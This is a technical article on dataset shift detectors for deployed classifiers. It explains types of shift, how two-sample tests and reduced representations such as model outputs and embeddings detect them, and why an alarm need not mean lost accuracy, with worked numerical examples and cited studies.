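# Benchmarking dataset shift detectors and judging when an alarm means lost accuracy

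## What a shift detector tests, and why that differs from lost accuracy

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in deployment. A dataset shift detector is a program that compares samples of the two and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Engineers use these alarms as a stand-in for the model's current accuracy, which they would rather measure directly. However, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the correlation between such alarms and actual performance loss as weak.

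The model here is a classifier, which assigns an input x, such as a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. The correct class is the label, y. Before release, the owners measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out labeled examples. These examples are the reference data, drawn from the source distribution, p. After release, inputs come from a target distribution, q, which may differ from p. A monitoring system divides these inputs into windows, such as a week of loan applications, and compares each window with the reference data. A window contains inputs and the classifier's predictions, but usually no labels.

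Labels are late or missing for ordinary reasons. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) points out that labeling in hospitals can take a specialist's time, and that many clinical models predict events that have not happened yet. If labels came at once, nobody would need a shift detector to judge accuracy, because they could count the errors.

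### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input. In the other factorisation, p(y) is the proportion of each class, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. In the table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

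Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of label to input does not, so the target distribution is q(x) p(y | x). For example, a clinic starts to receive older patients, but a patient with a given record is as likely to be ill as before. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class look the same, giving q(y) p(x | y). This happens when an epidemic increases the share of patients who are ill, but ill patients look the same as they did last year. Under concept shift, the relation of label to input changes while the inputs keep their distribution, giving p(x) q(y | x). This happens when the clinic sees the same mix of patients but the profession has revised its criteria for the diagnosis.

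The terminology varies. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), researchers who study data streams usually call a change in p(x) virtual drift and a change in p(y | x) real drift. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift.

These types are assumptions about labels that the monitor does not have, so the data often cannot show which one applies. In the setting of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. A real change also need not be of only one type. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes the criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks, and works with a wider family that contains both. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service where recorded listening activity falls.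 Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Alternatively, a failed database join may have filled the activity column with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before and a zero no longer means what it used to. The recorded shift can be the same in both cases.

### What the test computes

Most detectors rely on a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) defines the problem as testing whether p(x) equals q(x), and much later work follows this definition. The test does not use labels for the new data.

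The test's null hypothesis is that nothing has shifted. The test measures how far apart the two samples are, then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. One way to estimate this probability is to pool the samples, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the groups differ at least as much as the original samples did. The operator fixes a significance level in advance, commonly 5%, and the detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it.

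With a valid test at that level, about 5% of windows with no shift will set off a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of trials with a real shift in which the detector raises an alarm. It grows with the size of the shift and the number of samples. A small p-value therefore doesn't show how large a shift is, let alone how harmful. Even a trivial shift produces a tiny p-value if there is enough data, while a serious one may raise no alarm when there are few samples.

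The test assesses a whole population, which is a different task from flagging a single strange input. Rabanser and colleagues observe that the problem becomes anomaly detection when the new sample contains only one example, and their framework cannot determine whether an individual example is out of place. If a hospital's share of patients over 80 doubles, its population has shifted even though every patient is of a familiar kind. One corrupted scan among ten thousand good ones is an anomaly, but a population test will almost certainly miss it.

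### How a change in inputs becomes a change in accuracy

Divide the inputs into groups. Let p_g be the share of group g in the source distribution, q_g its share in the target distribution, and a_g the classifier's accuracy within the group. Under covariate shift the correct answers for given inputs have not changed, and neither has the classifier, so a_g stays the same provided the mix of inputs inside each group does too. (Finer groups make that proviso easier to meet; with one group per distinct input it always holds.) Accuracy was the sum of p_g a_g and is now the sum of q_g a_g. Subtracting gives

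change in accuracy = Σ (q_g − p_g) a_g

or in words, new share minus old share, times the model's accuracy in that group, summed over groups.

The shares add up to one before and after, so the differences q_g − p_g add up to zero. If the classifier is equally accurate on every group, its overall accuracy therefore stays the same, however much the shares move. More generally, the change in accuracy cannot exceed the total share that moved multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. A two-sample test on inputs responds to how much has moved but does not measure that gap. The same arithmetic applies to classes under label shift, where the change in accuracy is the change in each class's share times the classifier's accuracy on that class, summed over classes.

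When the labelling rule changes as well, the formula needs another term. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the full change in average loss as

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where 0 marks the source and 1 the target, ℓ is the loss, and Z(x) is the average loss at input x. The bracketed part is the effect of covariate shift. The last part is the effect of a changed relation between label and input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the bracket is the group formula with its sign reversed.

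The formula is hard to apply when a group is new, because the reference data contain few or no examples from which to estimate the model's accuracy on that group. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split the loss in accuracy into parts and give such inputs a separate term. In their example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could occur because Maryland has more of the people the model already found hard to predict, because it has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, or because people with the same recorded traits have different chances of having a job in the two states. Dividing the loss among these causes requires some labels from Maryland.

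### Three worked cases

*Case A.* A classifier is 95% accurate on each of two groups. One group's share of the population rises from 50% to 90%. The change in accuracy is 0.40 × 0.95 − 0.40 × 0.95 = 0, so overall accuracy stays at 95% despite the large shift in the population.

*Case B.* The classifier is 95% accurate in a large group and 55% accurate in a small one, and the small group's share rises from 5% to 15%. Accuracy was 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 93% before the shift and is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 89% after it. The error rate therefore rises from 7% to 11%, an increase of more than half.

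Suppose a detector compares the share of one group in 100 reference inputs with its share in 100 new ones, testing at the 5% level. By the usual normal approximation, it detects case A practically every time, with a typical p-value below one in a billion. It detects case B about two times in three, with a typical p-value near 0.02, and would need about 190 samples on each side to detect it 90% of the time. An engineer who ranked the two alarms by p-value would investigate the harmless one first. The figures for case B are also optimistic, because they assume that the group to count is known in advance. A detector that must search hundreds of pixels or columns for the difference will usually need more data.

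*Case C* starts with the two equal groups of case A before any shift, and the classifier answers a yes-or-no question. The inputs stay the same, but the correct answer reverses throughout one group. Accuracy drops from 95% to 5% in that group and from 95% to 50% overall. No test on the inputs can detect this. Such a test uses only the two samples of inputs, and q(x) equals p(x), so its result has the same distribution as it would without the change. The chance of an alarm is therefore the false alarm rate, 5%, at any sample size. Running the test on the classifier's outputs does not help, because the classifier computes its classes, its confidence and any measure of its uncertainty from x alone.

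*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this for scores meant to predict the model's error on each input, and checks it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Pooled over 10,000 images, the scores separated degraded from normal conditions well when the images had been corrupted, with an AUROC of 0.955. (AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a good one, so 0.5 is chance.) When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Solozobov ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club, a credit platform, tracking the features, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. Changing only the labels changed none of these in any window.

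Both papers are single-author preprints, but that matters little here because neither experiment could have had a different result if the code was correct. Solozobov presents the zero as a check on a known limit. How often deployed models meet a case as pure as C is open to dispute. A new fraud technique, for example, may well change both the payments and their labels. A detector can then pick up the change in the inputs, but it still can't show what happened to the labels.

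That last limitation applies beyond case C, even to shifts that a detector does detect. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift determine how labels relate to inputs in the target data. A spam filter illustrates this with simpler numbers than the paper's example of two overlapping bell curves. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail contain a link. The filter calls every message with a link spam and is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of messages with a link rises from 60% to 78%. If this is covariate shift, a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before, and accuracy falls to just under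 78%. If it is label shift, spam has grown to 80% of the mail, and accuracy rises to 86%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so any detector that uses only inputs must give the same result for both.

The operator has to decide whether a loss of accuracy counts as harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a sensible warning should ignore shifts that leave performance roughly unchanged, since those require no intervention. The operator therefore needs to set a tolerance in advance and count a shift as harmful only if it lowers performance by more than that amount. Case B is harmful with a tolerance of two points but not with a tolerance of five. The judgment also depends on which cases the accuracy is averaged over. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate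 in one hospital and 83% in another. Few clinicians would act on that difference, but it could hide a severe loss for some group of patients.

A benchmark of shift detectors therefore has to assess separately whether a detector notices a shift and whether its alarm indicates harm. Trials with and without a known shift measure the first, through the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and an alarm in case A counts as a success. Assessing harm requires labels for the target data and a stated tolerance, and the same alarm in case A then counts as a mistake.

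## Choosing what to test: raw inputs, reduced features or model outputs

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A detector could run its two-sample test on all of them, but most detectors first reduce each input to a shorter list of numbers and compare those lists. The form of the data that the test compares is called the representation, and the test cannot detect a shift that the representation leaves out.

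The main reason to reduce the number of features before testing is statistical power. Rabanser and colleagues note that kernel-based tests lose power badly when the data have many dimensions. Suppose, in a simple case, that a test adds up the squared differences between the two samples' averages over many independent, equally variable columns, and only one column has shifted. Every other column still contributes a chance difference, and the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of columns. Detecting the same shift among 3,072 columns therefore takes about ten times as many samples as among 32. Reducing the data to 32 columns helps only if they include the one that shifted.

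*Failing Loudly* compares the following representations:

| Representation | Size for one CIFAR-10 photograph | What the operator must fit or train |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3,072 numbers | Nothing |
| Principal components | 32 numbers | A rotation, on training inputs |
| Sparse random projection | 32 numbers | Nothing |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 numbers | Nothing |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 numbers | Two networks, on training inputs |
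| BBSDs | 10 class probabilities | Nothing beyond the deployed classifier |
| BBSDh | 1 predicted class | Nothing beyond the deployed classifier |
| Domain classifier | 1 guess, "reference" or "new" | A new classifier for every window |

### Reductions that ignore the classifier

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training inputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It then replaces each input with its coordinates along the first few directions. On CIFAR-10 the first 32 account for roughly 80% of the variance, and the test ignores the rest. Random noise is hard to detect this way because noise of equal strength in every pixel spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions. Only about 1% of the added variance falls in the 32 that the method keeps, and photographs already vary most in those directions.

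A sparse random projection multiplies the input by a random matrix that is chosen without using the data. The matrix entries are +√(v/K), 0 and −√(v/K), with probabilities 1/(2v), 1 − 1/v and 1/(2v), where K is the number of outputs and v is √D for an input of D numbers. (The paper prints v as 1/√D, which would make some of the probabilities greater than one.) For a CIFAR-10 photograph, about one entry in 55 is not zero, so each of the 32 outputs adds and subtracts about 55 randomly chosen pixel values. This roughly preserves the distance between two images that differ in many pixels. The projection is less suited to local changes, because more than half of the pixel values enter none of the 32 outputs.

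An autoencoder has two neural networks. The encoder φ compresses the input into a short code, and the decoder ψ reconstructs the input from that code. Training adjusts both to minimise ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖², the squared reconstruction error. The detector then tests only the codes. A trained encoder keeps what helps to reconstruct the training images, which tends to favour large areas of colour over small details, even when a small detail determines the class. An untrained autoencoder keeps its random starting weights, so it is another random projection, but a nonlinear one. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the image, so the codes depend on local patterns such as edges.

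None of these reductions uses labels, so nothing ensures that they keep the differences that matter for the classifier's task or drop the ones that don't.

### Representations that come from a classifier

Black-box shift detection (BBSD) tests the outputs of the deployed classifier, which already reduces each input to a few numbers. BBSDs uses all the class probabilities, and BBSDh uses only the most probable class. If blurred lenses lower a classifier's confidence from 99% to 70% without changing the predicted class, only BBSDs can detect the change. Both methods discard whatever the classifier has learned to ignore, such as the colour of the sky behind an aeroplane.

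A domain classifier learns a new reduction for each window. The operator splits the reference data and the new data into halves, trains a classifier on the first halves to tell the two sources apart, and tests it on the second halves. If the classifier does significantly better than chance, the two samples differ. This method can detect any difference the classifier can learn. The operator can also rank the new inputs by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new data, which helps in choosing examples to inspect.

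However, half of a small window may be too little data to train a domain classifier, which also has to be retrained for every test. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) left domain classifiers out of their comparison because they considered this retraining highly impractical for continuous monitoring.

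### Why a change in class proportions shows in the predictions

BBSD has a theoretical basis that the other reductions lack. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that under label shift, the mix of predicted classes changes if and only if the mix of true classes does. The proof also assumes that every class in the target data occurs in the source data and that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible.

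Write ŷ for the predicted class. The classifier computes ŷ from x alone, so if the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the predictions within that class do too, and q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y). Summing over the true classes gives

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

The numbers p(ŷ | y) form the confusion matrix, C. Each column belongs to one true class and lists how often the classifier gives each answer for it. In matrix form,

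mix of predictions = C × mix of true classes

If C is invertible, only one mix of true classes can produce a given mix of predictions, so any change in the class proportions changes the mix of predictions. The operator can then estimate the new proportions from the predictions. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated for this.

Take a diagnostic classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It flags 90% of ill patients and, wrongly, 20% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients are ill, the share it flags is

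0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π

When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged patients rises from 27% to 34%. We can recover the new prevalence from the flagged share, since (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.2, or 20%.

The slope of 0.7, which is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one and also the determinant of C, determines how much of the change reaches the predictions. By the usual normal approximation, a test at the 5% level needs about 900 patients on each side to detect this rise 90% of the time, compared with about 260 if it could use the true diagnoses. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the matrix is still invertible and the theorem still holds, but the share of flagged patients rises only from 51% to 52%, which takes about 52,000 patients on each side to detect. Consistent with this, Lipton and colleagues found in an experiment on handwritten digits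 that the test became more powerful as they trained the classifier for longer.

If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly one, the predictions are unrelated to the disease and the shift test cannot work. More commonly, the test fails because a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the class probabilities in that case, or merging classes. When cases of a rare disease double, the classifier may raise the disease's average probability from 2% to 4% but still never predict it. BBSDs can detect this change, but the predicted classes that BBSDh uses stay the same.

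Without the label shift assumption, only half of the theorem holds. The classifier is fixed, so if the true distribution of its predictions has changed, the inputs must have changed too. But an alarm doesn't show how they changed. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, and a new scanner lowers the specificity from 0.80 to 0.72. The classifier again flags 34% of patients, as it did when prevalence doubled. Accuracy, initially 81%, rises to 82% if the disease has spread but falls to 74% if the scanner is the cause.

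### Shifts that disappear in the reduction

When a detector raises no alarm, an operator relies on the other half of the theorem, which does not hold. A reduction maps many inputs to the same output, so the inputs can shift while the distribution of outputs stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they may be exceedingly unlikely without an adversary.

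A harmful case is easy to construct. In the diagnostic example, prevalence stays at 10%, but a change in the images halves the sensitivity to 0.45 and lowers the specificity to 0.75. The classifier correctly flags 0.45 × 10% of patients and wrongly flags 0.25 × 90%, so the total flagged is again 27%. It now misses more than half of the ill patients, but the extra false positives offset the newly missed cases in the total. BBSDh cannot detect this at any sample size. BBSDs can't either if the newly missed patients receive the same low probabilities that healthy patients used to receive, and the new false positives receive the high ones.

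An extreme example would be a fault that mirrors every picture sent to a classifier of left-turn and right-turn signs, where each kind makes up half of the total. The classifier would mistake each kind of sign for the other, as confidently as before, so its accuracy would fall from, say, 98% to 2% while the distribution of its outputs stayed the same. A test on the outputs would miss the fault, but a test on the pixels could detect it because the lettering in the pictures would be backwards.

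There is still a good argument for testing outputs. Training teaches a classifier to ignore differences that don't help it to predict the label, and a monitor that raises an alarm at each of them wastes its operator's time. If a change in the inputs leaves the outputs alone, perhaps the model had no use for whatever changed. The accuracy formula from the previous section shows when this holds. Let each group be the inputs with one particular output, s, and let a′_s be the classifier's accuracy on that group after the shift. Then

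change in accuracy = Σ (q_s − p_s) a_s + Σ q_s (a′_s − a_s)

BBSD responds only to the changes in share, q_s − p_s. When these are zero, the shift is harmless as long as each output is right as often as it was before. That is plausible when the sky changes colour behind every kind of aeroplane. The condition fails in the diagnostic example, where the share of flagged patients who are really ill falls from 33% to 17%. The absence of an alarm from an output detector is therefore reassuring only if we already assume that each output still means the same thing, which unlabelled data cannot establish.

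### Pretrained encoders

An operator who wants to test more than the model's outputs but less than the raw data can use an embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input in one of its inner layers. The network may be the deployed model or a separate encoder that someone else has trained on a large collection of images or text.

As in the formula behind BBSD, the distribution of embeddings under label shift is a mixture of one distribution per class, weighted by the new class proportions. If the encoder gives two classes similar embeddings, shifting the proportions between them barely alters the mixture. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, saw this in an experiment that it describes as not academic research. It embedded texts from three datasets with two pretrained models, BERT and FastText, and gradually increased the share of one class in each dataset.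 The methods it tried were less sensitive to extra neutral food reviews, whose embeddings overlapped with those of positive reviews, and one method missed that change entirely.

Researchers disagree about which model's embedding to use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) favours the language model's own representation of a text, arguing that a separate encoder may be misaligned with how the model processes language. In *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025) also take features from a network trained on the labelled task, and argue that such features have fewer dimensions and less noise. Their detector achieved F1 scores (a combined measure of missed shifts and false alarms) of 0.9 and 0.88 on two wireless datasets, ahead of ten standard methods.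 However, it tests the raw data alongside the learned features, so the scores don't isolate what the features contributed.

Roschewitz and colleagues take the opposite view. Features that a network learned for one task are skewed towards that task, they argue, and may omit the very changes a monitor should find. Their experiment is the most direct comparison of encoders. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, and created shifts by resampling the test images to change the prevalence of disease, the share of women, or the mix of scanners or source datasets. For each setting they drew 200 samples and counted the alarms. One detector was BBSDs. The others ran an MMD test on embeddings, which they first reduced to 32 principal components. Five encoders shared the same architecture, ResNet-50:

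- one with random weights;
- one trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection;
- the deployed medical classifier itself;
- one trained on ImageNet without labels;
- one trained without labels on the same kind of medical image.

The encoders trained without labels used self-supervision. They learned to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image and different embeddings to different images. To do this, an encoder has to keep most of the information that distinguishes one image from another, except for the differences the alterations introduce.

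No representation was best for every shift. The classifier's outputs were clearly the best for detecting changes in prevalence, as the theory predicts. Tests on embeddings detected fewer than half of those changes on average, even with 1,000 test images. When the share of women in the X-ray datasets changed, tests on the outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts, which is no better than the false alarm rate. The self-supervised encoders detected 85% of these shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. In one X-ray dataset, neither the medical classifier's own features nor those of the supervised ImageNet encoder revealed a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even in large samples. When the mix of scanners changed in the mammography data, tests on the outputs detected 25% of the shifts with 250 exams, while every encoder except the random one detected at least 80%. Surprisingly,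 the self-supervised ImageNet encoder sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images.

No adversary designed these shifts, so Rabanser and colleagues' guess that ordinary shifts rarely disappear when the data are reduced looks too optimistic, at least for classifier outputs. But the experiment measured whether detectors caught shifts, not whether they caught harm. If the pneumonia classifier is equally accurate for men and women, a detector that ignores a change in the share of women avoids a needless alarm.

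In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy under fourteen shifts and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The models they monitored classify the rows of a table, so they used pretrained encoders to turn images and texts into rows. On the five harmful shifts in images and texts, a BBSD test on class probabilities and a test on embeddings each raised an alarm in 86% of windows on average, although each was better on some datasets. On the seven harmless shifts, counting all types of data, the test on probabilities raised no alarm in 47% of windows and the test on embeddings in 37%, but more than half of that gap comes from a single dataset on diabetes patients.

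Testing the outputs therefore lost little when harm was defined by accuracy, unlike with the medical shifts, which Roschewitz and colleagues defined by sex or scanner. This fits the argument that shifts that don't change the outputs are often harmless, but the support is weak because there are only five shifts and the models differ.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no choice of representation can solve the problem completely. Any test on features also reacts to shifts among the inputs that the model gets right, and nobody can identify those inputs without labels.

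Some embeddings may track lost accuracy better than others. In *TabMF* (2026), the distance between the embeddings of two whole datasets had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published loss of accuracy across nine tabular tasks. Nine tasks are too few to rank encoders, as the paper notes, and an operator can't use a correlation across tasks to set the alarm threshold for one model.

If a detector tests features taken from the deployed model, replacing the model changes those features, so the operator has to validate the detector again. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, took features from just before the final layer of three networks that classify aerial photographs, and found that the same detector could behave differently from one network to another. On one set of new photographs, accuracy also fell by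 different amounts, from 98% to 84% for the smallest network but only from 99% to 91% for a vision transformer.

### Testing outputs and embeddings together

Since outputs and embeddings miss different shifts, an operator can test both. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one test on a classifier's scores and another on its embeddings, because the embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. The second test still misses anything the embeddings leave out. Roschewitz and colleagues combined BBSDs with an MMD test on self-supervised embeddings and corrected for running several tests. With 1,000 images, the combination detected over 80% of cases for nearly every shift they tried.

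They then used the pair to identify the type of shift. The method estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's predictions, resamples the reference data to match it, and compares the embeddings again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, and the method checks the outputs again to determine whether prevalence has changed too. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones.

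That accuracy depends on which shifts the experiment included, because a new scanner alters images in ways that a change in prevalence would not. But in the spam filter example from the previous section, resampling the reference data to 80% spam exactly reproduces the new share of messages with links, so the method would diagnose label shift even if the true cause were covariate shift.

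## Choosing the statistical test

After reducing its inputs to a representation, a detector needs a statistic that measures how far apart two samples are and a way to turn that statistic into a p-value. Sometimes the representation determines the type of test. For predicted classes, it is a test on counts, and for a domain classifier's guesses, it is a test on accuracy. When each input becomes a list of numbers, such as 32 principal components or ten class probabilities, the operator can test each dimension separately and combine the results, or run one joint test on all the dimensions.

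### One test per column

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of reference inputs at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If nothing has shifted and the column is continuous, the distribution of Z depends only on the sample sizes, so a formula gives the p-value. With n inputs in each sample, small p-values are close to 2 exp(−nZ²).

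With many columns, false alarms accumulate. Testing 3,072 unshifted columns at the 5% level would produce about 150 of them. The Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value falls below α/K, where α is the overall significance level and K the number of columns. The K chances of a false alarm then add up to at most α, however the columns depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction. Setting the p-value equal to α/K and solving for Z gives the gap a detector needs:

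Z = √(ln(2K/α) / n)

| Columns tested | Level for each test | Gap needed, 100 inputs per side | Gap needed, 1,000 inputs per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.27 | 0.085 |
| 3,072 | 0.000016 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

With 100 inputs on each side, the observed gap moves in steps of 0.01, so a single column needs a gap of 0.20 in practice. In a normally distributed column, moving the mean by half a standard deviation opens a gap of about 0.20, and a gap of 0.34 takes a shift of nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

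The sample size needed under the correction grows only logarithmically with K, the number of tests. With 3,072 tests, each must meet a significance level 3,072 times stricter than a single test would, but about 3.2 times as many samples make up for this.

A more serious weakness is that the gap cannot exceed the share of inputs that changed. If a fault corrupts 10% of the images, the true gap in any pixel is at most 0.10, however extreme the corrupted values are. Detecting a gap that size about half the time takes up to 370 inputs per side when testing one column, and up to 1,170 when testing 3,072 columns.

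With a large sample, the test detects differences that don't matter in practice. Rabanser and colleagues found that the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, differ even though they are supposed to be a random split. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set but are more open and centred in the test set. KS tests on the 784 pixels of the sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose the sixes after looking at the data, but the p-value would still be far below the threshold after correcting for a choice among ten digits. Their accuracy check classed the shift as harmless.

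The Bonferroni correction is too strict when columns are correlated, because the tests partly repeat each other. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) gives the example of BBSDs on a binary classifier, which runs a KS test on each of the two class probabilities. The probabilities add up to one, so both tests always give the same result. Bonferroni still halves the significance level of each test, so the detector's overall level is 2.5% instead of 5%.

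One remedy is to use the largest KS gap across all columns as a single statistic and find its p-value by shuffling inputs between the two samples. Each input keeps its whole row of numbers when it moves, so shuffling preserves the correlations between columns. The threshold then rises only as much as those correlations require.

### Counts of predicted classes

BBSDh gives one predicted class per input, and Pearson's chi-squared test compares how often each class occurs. The counts form a table with a row for the reference data, a row for the window and a column for each class. If nothing has shifted, the expected count E in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of inputs. With O as the observed count, the statistic is

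X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

summed over all cells. The p-value comes from the chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes.

The diagnostic classifier in the previous section flagged 27% of patients before prevalence doubled and 34% after. With 100 patients in each group, the expected counts are 30.5 flagged and 69.5 not flagged, and X² is 1.16, below the 3.84 threshold for a two-class test at the 5% level. With 900 patients in each group, the same percentages give an X² of 10.4 and a p-value of about 0.001.

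The threshold grows with the number of classes because every class adds chance variation. With ten classes it is 16.9, so a change that affects only two of them is harder to detect. The chi-squared distribution is an approximation, and a poor one when many expected counts are below about five. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and the window holds 100 images, most classes have few or no images. The operator should then merge rare classes or estimate the p-value by shuffling.

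### One test on all columns

The usual joint test is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Rabanser and colleagues use

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. The statistic combines three averages over pairs of inputs:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference data + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

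If both samples come from the same distribution, an input resembles the other sample as much as its own, so the terms cancel except for random variation. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore detect any difference present in the representation, given enough data.

The distribution of the statistic under no shift depends on the data, so detectors usually estimate it with a permutation test, the random reshuffling described in the first section. The program computes the similarity of every pair once and reuses the stored values in each of B shuffles. The p-value is

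(1 + number of shuffles with MMD² at least as large as the original) / (B + 1)

The smallest p-value a permutation test can produce with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). A few hundred shuffles are enough for one joint test at the 5% level, but testing each of 3,072 columns separately would require more than 61,000 shuffles per column to reach the Bonferroni level of 0.05/3,072.

The number of input pairs that MMD compares grows with the square of the sample size, from about 2 million for 1,000 inputs per side to 200 million for 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran MMD on at most 1,000 target inputs.

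The operator also has to set σ, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The median heuristic, a common rule, sets σ from the median distance between pairs of inputs. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) tested this rule in simulations in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions*. The rule gave the highest detection rate when they used a Gaussian kernel like the one above to compare normal distributions with different means. Larger values of σ worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a kernel of matching shape.

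### How dimension changes the choice

The previous section gave a rough argument that a joint test on 3,072 columns needs about ten times as many samples as one on 32. The exact result is in Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing*. They analyse MMD with a linear kernel, for which MMD² is simply the squared distance between the two samples' means. Suppose that the D columns are independent with a standard deviation of one, and that the two means lie a distance d apart. For a weak shift and n inputs on each side, a test at the 5% level has

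detection rate ≈ Φ(−1.645 + n d² / √(8D))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second term is the signal-to-noise ratio. When someone adds unchanged columns, n must grow with √D to keep this ratio constant, and √(3,072/32) is 9.8. (The formula assumes that n d² is small compared with D. In the fuller version, the factor is still 9.8 for a detection rate of 50%, but about 8 for 90%.)

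A Gaussian kernel has the same problem. Ramdas and colleagues prove that it has the same power as the linear kernel against a difference in means when its width is well above the value given by the median heuristic. Their simulations suggest that this also holds at that value.

Dimension affects separate tests differently than a joint test, and which approach is better depends on how the shift is spread across the columns. The table shows roughly how many inputs per side each approach needs to detect half of all shifts with d = 0.5. The joint figures come from the formula, and the separate figures assume a Bonferroni-corrected test of each column's mean.

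| Shift | Test | 32 columns | 3,072 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column moves by 0.5 standard deviations | Separate | 80 | 150 |
| | Joint | 105 | 1,030 |
| All columns move slightly, for the same total d | Separate | 330 | 16,000 |
| | Joint | 105 | 1,030 |

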